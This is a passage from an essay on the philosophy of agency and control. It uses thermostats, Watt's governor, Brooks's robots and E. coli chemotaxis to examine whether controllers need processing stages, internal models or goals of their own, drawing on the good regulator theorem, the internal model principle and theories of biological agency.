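Brooks's group used this design for several tasks. Genghis, a six-legged robot with 57 of these small machines, walked over uneven ground and followed people by their body heat. Herbert, the robot whose layers Franklin and Graesser counted as separate agents, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm started reaching when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning, so the part that drove the wheels did not have to send the arm a message. Its hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers.

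Brooks's robots process information, though no single stage handles all of it. Each small machine receives messages, changes state and sends messages out, much as the toy thermostat does. Brooks therefore replaced one long cycle with many short ones that run at the same time. His robots are good evidence that walking and avoiding obstacles do not need a central planner, but weaker evidence that a controller can do without intermediate states.

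David Kirsh argued in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that the approach suits tasks in which the surroundings cue each action, but is less suited to tasks that depend on absent things or on comparing alternatives. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, whom Bechtel cites, made a similar point about "representation-hungry" problems such as long-range planning. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported a practical limit in 1991. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers independently, and the layers became increasingly complex.

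Many later robots combined fast reactive layers with a slower planner, but Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks, built a robot called Toto that had no central planner. Toto stored landmarks in a network of small behaviours and used them to return to places it had visited, even when it could not currently sense them. This ability therefore requires a memory of the place but not a central planner.

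### Hurley's sandwich

The philosopher Susan Hurley made a more general criticism in *Consciousness in Action* (1998). In the standard picture of the mind, information passes from perception to cognition to action. Hurley called this the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling. She contrasted it with a mind made of layers, each of which runs from sensing to movement and back through the environment, as in Brooks's robots.

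She also objected to treating perception as the mind's input and action as its output. Outputs, such as an attempt to move, can affect what a person perceives even when the sensory input stays the same. When people with paralysed eye muscles try to look to one side, the scene can seem to jump, although neither the eye nor the image on the retina has moved.

This kind of evidence counts against a strict one-way sequence, but it does not rule out a separate stage between sensing and acting. An electronic thermostat forms a loop with its room and still has a chip between its sensor and its relay. Hurley did not deny that people reason, but she thought reasoning might arise from many layers working together, without needing its own place between perception and action. In a machine as simple as a thermostat, we can find out whether there is a separate stage by examining the parts inside.

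### A strip of two metals

Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel as they warm, so the strip bends. In a strip 10 centimetres long and one millimetre thick, the free end moves about a twentieth of a millimetre for each degree. As the room cools, the free end moves towards an electrical contact, and when they touch, current flows and the heater comes on.

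The thermostat's bimetallic strip is the sensor because its bend depends on the temperature. It is also the comparator, since it touches the contact only when the temperature is below the set point, and it is part of the switch because the current flows through it. No part of the device produces a reading and sends it to another part.

An electronic thermostat does the same job with parts that a technician can separate. A thermistor, whose resistance depends on its temperature, produces a voltage. A chip converts the voltage into a number and compares it with a stored set point, and a relay switches the heater. If the technician replaces the thermistor with an ordinary resistor, the chip will respond as if the room were always at one temperature. Changing the set point alters the comparison but not the thermistor or the relay.

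The contrast is only partial. The dial on an older thermostat often changes the set point by moving the contact closer to the strip or further away, without changing how the strip bends. To that extent, the user can adjust the comparison separately from the sensing. The bend is also an intermediate state that depends on the temperature and affects the current, so by Bechtel's standard it represents temperature just as the governor's arms represent speed.

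With a small magnet beside the contact, the strip can behave as the toy thermostat's table describes. As the room warms, the magnet holds the contact closed at 20 degrees, and the strip pulls free only at 21. As the room cools, the gap at 20 degrees is too wide for the magnet to close, and the contact snaps shut at 19. The device's one bit of memory is whether the strip is touching the contact. The device matches all six entries of the table without looking any of them up. The sequence of acting, reading and updating therefore comes from the notation for state machines, which divides time into steps. A device can fit that notation without having a separate stage for each.

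### Measuring and altering constraints

Bechtel later worked with Leonardo Bich and Jason Winning on an account of what makes something a control mechanism. It starts from *constraints*, which limit how energy or material can flow. The walls of a steam engine's cylinder are a constraint because they stop the steam from expanding in every direction and make it push the piston. Some constraints, such as valves, can change. A control mechanism takes a measurement and, depending on the result, alters one of these changeable constraints in another mechanism.

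In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, receptors on the surface respond to chemicals in the water, and a protein inside the cell carries the effect to the motors that turn its tail-like filaments. When the protein binds to a motor, the motor is more likely to reverse, which makes the bacterium tumble and set off in a new direction. The motor would turn without the receptors, but the receptors affect when it reverses.

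The account distinguishes some cases that feedback alone does not. In Weinberger's bath, the water settles at a level where outflow equals inflow, and returns to it if somebody removes a bucketful. But nothing in the bath measures the level and alters a constraint, since the drain stays the same size. A cistern with a float valve meets the account's requirement because the float rises with the water and closes the inlet. The doorstop does not, because it is a fixed constraint on the door and measures nothing.

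Watt's governor meets the account's conditions because its arms measure the speed and its linkage alters the valve. The account therefore distinguishes the governor from the engine it controls, a distinction that van Gelder's description tends to blur. It requires measurement and an effect on a constraint, but not the computational governor's middle stage, in which a comparison or calculation comes between them. The same part may measure and affect the constraint at once.

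A boiler's safety valve is a more extreme case. A spring holds a plug against an opening, and when the steam pushes harder than the spring, it lifts the plug and escapes. The plug's movement both registers the pressure and alters the constraint on the steam, so the valve has no counterpart to the governor's arms. If this counts as control, control does not need an intermediate part. A defender of the account could deny that the plug measures anything, since the steam merely pushes it. But rotation merely lifts the governor's arms too, and presumably either movement counts as a measurement because of what somebody built the device to do.

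A middle part plays a larger role when several measurements affect the same constraint. To make the steam valve respond to the boiler's pressure as well as the engine's speed, an engineer could connect the governor's arms to one end of a bar and a pressure gauge to the other, and let the middle of the bar move the valve. The position of the middle would depend on both measurements without matching either. It would be an intermediate state that combines information, and the bar would be a separate part that somebody could replace. However, the bar would still move at the same time as everything else.

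## Must a working controller contain a model of what it controls?

Even a controller with no separate processing stage might contain an internal model, meaning something that represents the state or behavior of its surroundings. Several accounts of agency require such a model, and Miehling and colleagues say the thermostat falls short partly because its only model of heating is implicit in its design. But in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and Ashby, who built the homeostat, presented a theorem that seems to imply that any thermostat that works well enough contains a model. They wrote that people had treated model-making as optional, and that their theorem showed it was compulsory. They also concluded that a brain that regulates well enough to keep its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

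### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

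Suppose the temperature outside is 0, 5 or 10 degrees with equal probability, and a heater can add 10, 15 or 20 degrees to it. A regulator that adds 20, 15 and 10 degrees respectively always keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the room temperature is zero. If the regulator instead adds either 15 or 20 degrees, with equal probability, when it is 5 degrees outside, the room is at 20 degrees five times in six and at 25 one time in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits.

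The proof generalises this example. If a regulator's random choice in one state of the system sometimes leads to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B, the regulator is not optimal. Always choosing the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby consider this unnecessarily complex. Without such randomness, the state of the system determines the action, so r = h(s) for some mapping h, and this mapping is all they mean by calling the regulator a model of the system.

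The word "every" in their title is therefore wrong. They partly admit this when they say that some optimal regulators are not models, though all of those are needlessly complex. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it does not clearly state the theorem's assumptions or conclusion, so he worked out his own version. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the system's state exactly, although the paper first describes a regulator that does not.

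A bigger problem is that the theorem's "model" need not carry any information. If a room is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the best regulator adds the same amount of heat every day. Its action is still a function of the weather, because a constant is a function, but it tells us nothing about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes the same point and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy with little to do with models. It also repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. This thermostat is excellent by the 1970 standard, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies.

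Thermostats fit the theorem badly. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the error it produces, and they call the second kind "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example of the first kind is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its brain warms up without cooling first. A thermostat that measures only the room's temperature can't respond until the room cools. Conant and Ashby say much of their argument still applies to such devices, but they concentrate on regulators that respond to causes.

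The toy thermostat isn't optimal by their measure. Its room spends half its time at 20 degrees and a quarter each at 19 and 21, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. A memoryless device that heats at 19 and stops at 20 makes the room alternate between those temperatures, which gives only 1 bit. The memoryless device is also a "model" of the room in the 1970 sense, because the room's temperature determines what the heater does. The toy thermostat, which has memory, is not a model in this sense, because its heater may be on or off at 20 degrees.

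### When a controller has to store a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. He first replaced the regulator's perfect knowledge with data x, which are only evidence about the state s. He also assumed that the regulator maximises expected utility. Its best action then depends on the data only through P(s | x), the probability of each state given the data, so two sets of data that give the same probabilities have the same best action. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated the probabilities and discarded the data.

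*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for regulators that minimise entropy. It acknowledges that all these theorems are about behaviour and leave the regulator's internal structure open. A regulator can behave as if it had calculated a probability without calculating anything, just as the thermostat with five billion rows behaves as if it had only two states.

Wentworth's second step was to make the regulator store something. Suppose a controller reads a barometer in the morning and learns only in the evening which job it has to do. If the only possible job is to cover the pipes when frost is more likely than not, it can store one bit and forget the rest. But if there are many possible jobs, each worth doing above a different probability of frost, it has to store the probability itself. Wentworth proved that what a regulator stores must be equivalent to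 the full set of probabilities P(s | x) under four conditions:

- it makes optimal decisions;
- some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until it decides;
- storage is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions;
- later information can set so many different tasks that any difference in the probabilities would matter to at least one of them.

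A regulator that meets these conditions has a model in a much more ordinary sense than Conant and Ashby's. The toy thermostat does not meet them. It stores one bit from earlier readings, but it always has the same task, so it only needs information about the room that bears on that task.

### Is the model only in the designer?

We can also look inside a controller for a model. Richard Kennaway did this in an online discussion of control systems, and argued that neither a thermostat nor a car's cruise control contains one. By a model he meant signals that relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. Some controllers do contain such models. A Smith predictor, which engineers use when a plant responds after a delay, simulates the plant and uses the simulation to set its output.

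Kennaway could find no model in a thermostat. Its rule, "turn on if below T1, turn off if above T2", does not correspond to anything outside it. A cruise control senses the car's speed but not the slope of the road, the headwind or the number of passengers. Its designer used a model of the car to choose the controller's settings, but did not put that model into the device. Kennaway argued that, once running, the device works only by means of what the designer put into it, whatever reasoning led the designer to it.

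One critic replied that a controller has a model whenever knowing the controller's state lets us describe its environment more briefly. A thermostat would then have a model, because its sensor reading tells us roughly how warm the room is. Kennaway was willing to call the bend in a bimetallic strip a trivial model of the temperature, with one variable and no other structure. But a thermometer can contain the same strip and controls nothing. He concluded that the rule, not the trivial model, explains how the thermostat controls the room.

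Another critic compared the thermostat to a person who repeats an earlier decision in a familiar situation without thinking it through again. The person is still acting rationally, and in the critic's view the thermostat likewise depends on its designer's reasoning. Kennaway did not dispute that this reasoning explains why the rule suits ordinary rooms, but that does not mean the thermostat contains the reasoning. The thermostat lacks a person's usual ability to reconsider an old decision when it stops working.

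The same thermostat can work in many different rooms. If it contained a model of its room, we might expect it to need a different model in each. A critic of this argument replied that thermostats work so widely because rooms warm slowly and smoothly, and that a simple controller may oscillate or settle at the wrong value in a system that responds differently. So the thermostat's rule does depend on how rooms warm. But a key also depends on the shape of its lock, and we would not normally say that the key contains a model of the lock.

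A more technical objection is harder to answer. When a plant is linear, its noise is Gaussian and performance is measured by squared error, no controller can do better on average than the best linear one. A second controller that explicitly stores probabilities for the plant's state and updates them by Bayes' rule would produce the same outputs. Either controller could take over from the other at any moment, using only the other's internal state and the current signals. If the second controller has a model, it seems arbitrary to deny that the first has one merely because no separate part of it looks like a table of probabilities.

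The person who raised this objection also noted that the same linear controller can be optimal for several problems, with different plants, disturbances and costs. Its wiring alone therefore doesn't determine a model of the plant. To work out the model implicit in it, we first have to decide what its goal is and what signals it has to follow. This point answers the objection better than Kennaway's definition does, because it doesn't require the model to be a separate part.

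### The integrator and the constant disturbance

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the *internal model principle*, which gives a reason to expect a model inside certain controllers. People often summarise it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post from the Dovetail fellowship, says that "every word needs a footnote" in this summary.

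Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its set point, and suppose that

x′ = −x + u + d,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's output and d is a disturbance, such as heat from the sun. Suppose the sun is steady, with d = 1, and the controller opposes the error in proportion to its size, with u = −9x. Then x′ = −10x + 1, and the room settles where this is zero, at x = 0.1.

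Replacing the 9 with 99 reduces the error to 0.01, but no number eliminates it because, as with a cruise control on a hill, the output would disappear along with the error. Hayes also warns in *Everything Is Under Control* that a controller that responds too strongly can magnify errors, especially when feedback is delayed.

An integrator, the part that keeps the running total of past errors in a cruise control, solves the problem. Let q be this total, and let

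q′ = x and u = −9x − 9q.

The room and controller can now come to rest only when q stops changing, which means x is zero. The first equation then requires u = −1, so q settles at 1/9. If the sun becomes twice as strong, q rises to 2/9 and the error returns to zero.

A constant disturbance obeys the law d′ = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same law, q′ = 0, and its value is proportional to the disturbance it is cancelling. In this sense the integrator models a constant disturbance, but it does not model one that grows steadily. If the sun's heat increases by one unit per unit of time, this controller leaves an error of 1/9, and removing that error requires a second integrator. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls smoothly once a day, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of one day. In general, a controller that exactly cancels every disturbance of a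 certain kind, whatever its size, must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal.

The words "whatever its size" are essential, because a designer who knew that the disturbance would always be 1 could use u = −9x − 1 without an integrator. But if the disturbance rose to 2, an error of 0.1 would return.

The principle partly answers Kennaway, who included cruise controls with integrators among his examples. He dismissed the bend in the strip because a thermometer has it too, but the integrator is the part that removes the error. Still, the integrator models very little, since it reaches the same value whether the extra heat comes from the sun, a crowd of people or a faulty heater, and it does not describe how the room responds to heating. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem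 define an internal model so loosely that even systems that don't use one qualify. He denies that either proves that an agent needs an internal model of the world to act optimally.

The internal model principle does not apply to the toy thermostat or to Watt's governor, because neither removes the error exactly.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan of the good regulator theorem but redefine what it means to have a model. For them, a controller has a model if an observer can treat its states as beliefs about its environment that change sensibly as readings arrive. They prove that every good regulator has a model in this sense, even a regulator that is far from optimal and senses little of its environment.

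In their account of regulation, the *good set* contains the combinations of controller state and environment state that the observer counts as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. A controller is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists, because it can then succeed indefinitely from a suitable starting point.

Suppose the good set for the toy thermostat contains every combination in which the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. There are six. From (ON, 21) the room warms to 22, and from (OFF, 19) it cools to 18, so these two lead out of the good set. The other four lead to one another:

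(ON, 19) → (ON, 20) → (OFF, 21) → (OFF, 20) → (ON, 19).

These four make up the regulating set. Within it, the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the thermostat is in state ON, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is in state OFF. We can therefore say that ON "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 and OFF "believes" it is at 20 or 21. In general, if R is the regulating set, the belief attached to controller state x is

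ψ(x) = the set of all y such that (x, y) is in R.

These beliefs should change as a careful reasoner's would. Imagine somebody who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heater. The room must then be at 20 or 21, and a reading of "middle" or "hot" tells her which. The thermostat compares with such a reasoner as follows:

| State and attributed belief | Reading | What the reasoner concludes | Next state and attributed belief |
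|---|---|---|---|
| ON: 19 or 20 | middle | 20 | ON: 19 or 20 |
| ON: 19 or 20 | hot | 21 | OFF: 20 or 21 |
| OFF: 20 or 21 | middle | 20 | OFF: 20 or 21 |
| OFF: 20 or 21 | cold | 19 | ON: 19 or 20 |

The thermostat's new belief always includes the reasoner's conclusion but is less precise. After a middle reading in state ON, she knows that the room is at exactly 20, while the thermostat's state still allows 19. Virgo and colleagues permit this, because a reasoner may forget details that she no longer needs. They call ψ a *consistent belief map* if, for every state x and reading s,

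update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The left side is what the reasoner would conclude from the old belief, the action r(x) and the reading s. The right side is the belief attached to the controller's next state, and ⊆ means that the left set lies inside the right one. A cold reading in state ON would contradict the thermostat's belief, as would a hot reading in state OFF, so the condition doesn't limit the next belief in those two cases.

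The observer similarly gives each controller state a goal, which is the set of environment states that the good set allows with it. For both ON and OFF, the goal is 19, 20 or 21 degrees. A controller is a *subjective good regulator* if its beliefs are consistent, each state's belief lies within its goal, and at least one state has a belief that some environment could satisfy.

Virgo and colleagues prove that a controller is a good regulator if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with these beliefs and goals. They match the conditions of the two definitions one by one. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when at least one state has a non-empty belief. It lies inside the good set exactly when every belief lies inside its goal. If the system never leaves the regulating set, then whenever the room's temperature fits the controller's present belief, the next temperature fits its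 next belief. This also makes the beliefs consistent, because the reasoner's conclusion contains exactly the next temperatures that agree with the reading.

The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set written in another form. The theorem therefore shows that we can describe successful regulation in terms of beliefs without adding anything to the mechanism or finding a part that its builder had overlooked. The beliefs are also true while the room is undisturbed, so anyone who finds the thermostat in state ON can infer that the room is at 19 or 20. If somebody opens a window and the room falls to 17, the belief attached to ON is false.

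### The doorstop and the detective

By the same theorem, a doorstop that holds its door open has a belief about the door and its surroundings, which is that they are somewhere in the regulating set. This is its only belief, because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues describe it as reasoning that the world is in the regulating set now and will still be there after the next step, so the same belief will do. The belief may be very complicated if the surroundings are, but it never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anybody should take it seriously.

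Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs the theorem attributes to the detective would track what she finds out. Most systems lie between the two, partly tracking their environment and partly relying on it to behave conveniently. The toy thermostat's model is only slightly less trivial than the doorstop's, with two beliefs that overlap at 20 degrees. But they do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, so their theorem cannot settle which systems have more than a trivial one.

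They also reject the practical lesson Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that the designer of a regulator should start by building a model. A carpenter can make a doorstop without putting any knowledge of doors inside it, although an observer can interpret the finished doorstop as having some.

The observer has to choose where to draw the boundary of the agent, what to treat as its goal, and how to interpret it as reaching that goal. The last choice matters even when the first two are fixed. Suppose we widen the toy thermostat's good set to temperatures from 18 to 22. The same four-step cycle is still a regulating set, but so is a larger set in which the room may be anywhere from 18 to 21 in state ON and from 19 to 22 in state OFF. State ON can then be consistently interpreted as the belief "19 or 20" or the belief "18 to 21", depending on which set the observer uses.

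The choice of goal can also make success trivial. If every temperature counts as good, the set of all combinations is a regulating set, and even the thermostat with the reversed heater is a good regulator. Its belief is then complete uncertainty, because every temperature is compatible with either state.

Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and they compare this with Dennett's intentional stance. But they think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, so not every interpretation works. Nobody can interpret the reversed thermostat as keeping its room between 19 and 21 degrees, because no regulating set for that goal exists. The theorem therefore limits which beliefs and goals fit a device, but too loosely to exclude the doorstop.

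### Agents with many goals

A result with stricter conditions applies to neither the doorstop nor the thermostat. In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, including some with several steps, and comes reasonably close to the best possible chance of success on each. The agent can see the full state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, with fixed probabilities. They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can estimate these probabilities. The estimates become more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and can handle goals with more steps.

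The method is to give the agent a choice of goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a faulty heater works on only 70 per cent of the agent's attempts to turn it on. The agent must choose whether to aim for the heater to work at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or more than k times. If k is 50, a competent agent will choose "more than 50", and if k is 90 it will choose "at most 90". Its choice changes when k is near 70, which reveals how reliable the heater is. Using only ten attempts would give a much rougher estimate.

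Nobody can put such a choice to the toy thermostat, because it has only one, fixed goal. No method could recover the heater's reliability from the thermostat's table either. Turning the heater on is the right response to a cold room whether the heater works 70 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so the same six entries suit both cases. Adding a dial would not help, because each setting would use the same rule at a different temperature.

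Richens and colleagues show that an agent competent only at immediate goals, however many it has, need not have learned the probabilities of outcomes. To decide to turn on a heater that works 70 per cent of the time, the agent only needs to know that leaving it off would be worse. The exact figure starts to matter when the agent must compare longer plans. Wentworth's repaired theorem depends on a similar condition, that a regulator may face many tasks and cannot tell in advance which details will matter.

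Even this theorem covers only what we can infer from a policy, not how the agent stores that information. We could get the same probabilities by asking the same questions of a gigantic lookup table that made the same choices, although no single row represents how the environment behaves.

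## Must an agent maintain itself and set its own goals?

The agent that Richens and colleagues describe can pursue many goals, but somebody else supplies them. The toy thermostat's single goal also comes from outside, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room gets cold. One tradition in biology and philosophy holds that living things differ from such devices because they must act to go on existing, and that this gives them goals of their own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned this idea into three conditions:

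- *individuality*: the system itself, and not an observer, determines what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings;
- *interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its interactions with those surroundings;
- *normativity*: the system regulates these interactions by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

They apply the conditions to five cases, and only the last case meets all three.

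| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | yes | no | yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium steering in a way that depends on its metabolism | yes | yes | yes |

The first condition excludes things that are units only because people treat them as units, such as a workplace made up of a desk, lamp and computer. Barandiaran and colleagues think the same is true of clocks and most robots. They argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, a second observer would have to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on without end.

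The second condition is harder to define. Energy is a poor guide, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still seems to be acting. (The 1943 paper on purpose counted a soaring bird as passive.) Statistical influence doesn't work either. Once in the air, somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it move in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for *modulation*, in which a system changes the conditions of its own interaction:

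dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q.

In the first two equations, the system's state S and the environment's state E affect each other under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the system changes one or more of those conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver leaps and goes from standing on rock to falling through air, and the bird moves its wings slightly, which changes how the wind carries it.

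In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes whose organisation produces all three properties. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and it modulates its interaction with that environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

Very simple cells can meet this definition. Their chemical reactions produce a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell therefore has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. It also has a norm, because some conditions let the reactions continue and others end them. If the cell pumps ions through its membrane against their natural direction of flow, it is an active source of the exchange with its surroundings. None of this requires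 a brain or anything like a belief. Barandiaran and colleagues add that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since other kinds of process might form a network of the same type.

### Where the thermostat and the governor fail

A thermostat fails the first condition because its parts do not keep one another in existence. A thermometer taken out of it and left in a drawer will still be a thermometer years later, while a cell's membrane decays once the cell's reactions stop. It also fails the third condition. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only satisfy norms set from outside, such as a function someone else has given them to optimise. If a technician recalibrated the toy thermostat to keep its room at 40 degrees, the people in the room would suffer, but the thermostat would be no worse off.

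The governor also fails the conditions of individuality and norms. Whether it fails the second condition, interactional asymmetry, depends on how one describes it. *Defining Agency* cites Watt's governor as the standard example of mere coupling, in which two things continuously affect each other, but one could also describe the opening of the steam valve as a condition p that the governor alters. The toy thermostat's heater setting allows the same two descriptions, because it is both a variable in the loop and the condition that determines whether the room warms or cools. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the difference between modulation and coupling is often the modeller's choice, so the case against both machines rests on the other two conditions.

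A small change can make a thermostat's operation depend on the temperature it controls. Suppose it hangs in a shed and runs on a battery that fails in frost. By keeping the shed from freezing, it now helps to maintain one of its own processes, as the second half of the definition requires. It still fails the first half, because nothing it does produces or repairs its battery, sensor or switch.

### How a bacterium steers towards food

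The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs between tumbles. When its receptors detect more food, they become less active, which makes the bacterium tumble less, so runs towards food last longer on average. But if the receptors' activity depended only on the amount of food, a bacterium in a rich area would hardly ever tumble, even while swimming away from the richest part.

The bacterium avoids this by *adaptation*. Within minutes of a change in the food concentration, the activity of its receptors returns to its resting level, although the new concentration remains. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors and makes them more active, while another removes them. In a simplified version of this loop, let a be the receptors' activity, a₀ its resting level, m the effect of the methyl groups and c the effect of the food:

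a = m − c and m′ = k(a₀ − a),

where k is a positive constant that sets how fast the tags change. Suppose a₀ is 10 and c has been steady at 5, so m is 15. If c jumps to 8, the activity drops to 7. The methyl groups then build up until m is 18, and the activity is back at 10. They act as an integrator, like the running total in a car's cruise control.

The loop also measures whether conditions are improving. If c rises at a steady rate r, the activity settles at a₀ − r/k. With k at 0.1 per second and c rising by 0.2 per second, it settles at 8, and the bacterium tumbles less than usual. If c falls at the same rate, the activity settles at 12 and the bacterium tumbles more. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* likewise describes integral control as a robust way to sense change over time.

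Earlier experiments had shown that this adaptation stays precise even when the levels of the proteins involved change dramatically. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained why by proving that a leading model of the pathway has integral feedback built into its structure. They also argued that some form of integral feedback is necessary for activity to return exactly to its resting level whatever the protein levels. Their result concerns a model of one well-studied species, and Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complex pathways. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that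 perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough.

The thermostat's loop holds the room's temperature steady, whereas the bacterium's loop holds its own receptors' activity steady. The bacterium steers through what it does while that activity is away from its resting level. Each turn also affects what the bacterium senses next, which creates a second loop through the water. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) calls this second loop "behavioral feedback" and points out that it can keep the receptors working far from their resting state.

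### What does an equally good controller lack?

Suppose an engineer programs the same equations into a tiny swimming robot with a sugar sensor and a propeller. No test of how they steer towards sugar would tell the robot and the bacterium apart. On the 2009 account, the difference lies outside the control loop. The bacterium uses the food to rebuild its receptors, its motors and the enzymes that adjust them, so if it steers badly for long enough, it will starve and its controller will be lost. The robot runs on a battery that somebody else charges, so finding sugar makes no difference to whether it keeps working.

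This answer relies on facts about the whole bacterium, but the simplified loop has no part that detects whether the bacterium is hungry. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent's regulation must come from the system as a whole. A part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts on the system like an outside constraint. This may be why their table specifies steering that depends on metabolism. They leave open what to say about reflexes, which help an organism but work independently of the rest of it. A bacterium that steered the same way whether starving or well fed would have a norm of its own, but its steering mechanism would be much like a thermostat.

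### Agency as internal control

On the 2009 account, an agent's goals come from within it. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), argue that goal-directedness usually comes from outside, and that agency is something different. They call a system goal-directed if it can reach the same path from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. They think a larger surrounding structure, which they call a *field*, directs such a system. For example, a dung beetle rolls its ball straight away from the dung pile by following polarised light in the sky. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's brain is necessary but cannot supply the direction. They also count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it.

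For Babcock and McShea, agency is control of a system by fields inside it. They compare a swimmer whom a current drags away from the beach with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but the second swimmer's own wants direct her muscles. Babcock and McShea think of these wants as large patterns of brain activity that surround and direct smaller centres of motor control. In their view, agency comes in degrees and generally increases with the number of such levels inside a system.

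A thermostat seems to be goal-directed on this account, since the air around its sensor directs it and the room's temperature recovers after a draught. But it has hardly any agency, because it contains so few levels. In a thermostat with a bimetallic strip, the warmth of the room acts almost directly on the switch.

Babcock and McShea say that a bacterium has more agency when it runs and tumbles aimlessly than when it climbs towards food. In water with no food gradient, nothing outside the bacterium is directing it. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably say the reverse, since they think regulation that helps the bacterium survive makes it an agent. Babcock and McShea accept that a bacterium with full agency may starve, and think organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to their surroundings. Their view separates how much a system determines its own behaviour from how well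 that behaviour serves it, two questions that are often confused when people call something an agent.

Their reliance on size and containment is harder to defend. They credit a hurricane with some agency because its huge rotating winds surround and direct its eye. In an electronic thermostat, a chip directs a relay but does not surround it. An engineer could mount the relay inside a ring-shaped chip without changing what either part does, and it's hard to see why this would make the thermostat more of an agent.

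### Perspectives without minds

*The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning 2019) starts from two assumptions that seem to conflict. Agents are real, not just useful fictions, because somebody has to exist to make up a fiction. But nature has no single correct line between agents and everything else, so whether something is an agent depends on a perspective. If that perspective always belonged to another agent, there would be the same endless series of observers that worried Barandiaran and colleagues. Winning concludes that an agent must be an agent relative to its own perspective, and that having a perspective requires neither a mind nor life.

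The simplest thing with a perspective is what Winning calls an *observer-worker system*. It sorts events into categories, ignores differences within each category, and responds to each category in a definite way. Some molecules in cells do this when they recognise another molecule as faulty and intervene. Such a system sets a standard because it treats some things as the same and others as different, whether or not anyone is watching.

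The toy thermostat appears to qualify because it treats both 5 degrees and 19 degrees as "cold" and switches to ON for either. The governor fits less well because its arms and valve move continuously and do not sort speeds into categories, and the doorstop does not sort anything.

On Winning's stricter account, a controller must determine an outcome, not merely make it more likely. Someone who takes vitamins may influence whether she catches a cold, but she doesn't control it. By this standard, a thermostat controls its heater's setting but may only influence the room's temperature if other people open the windows.

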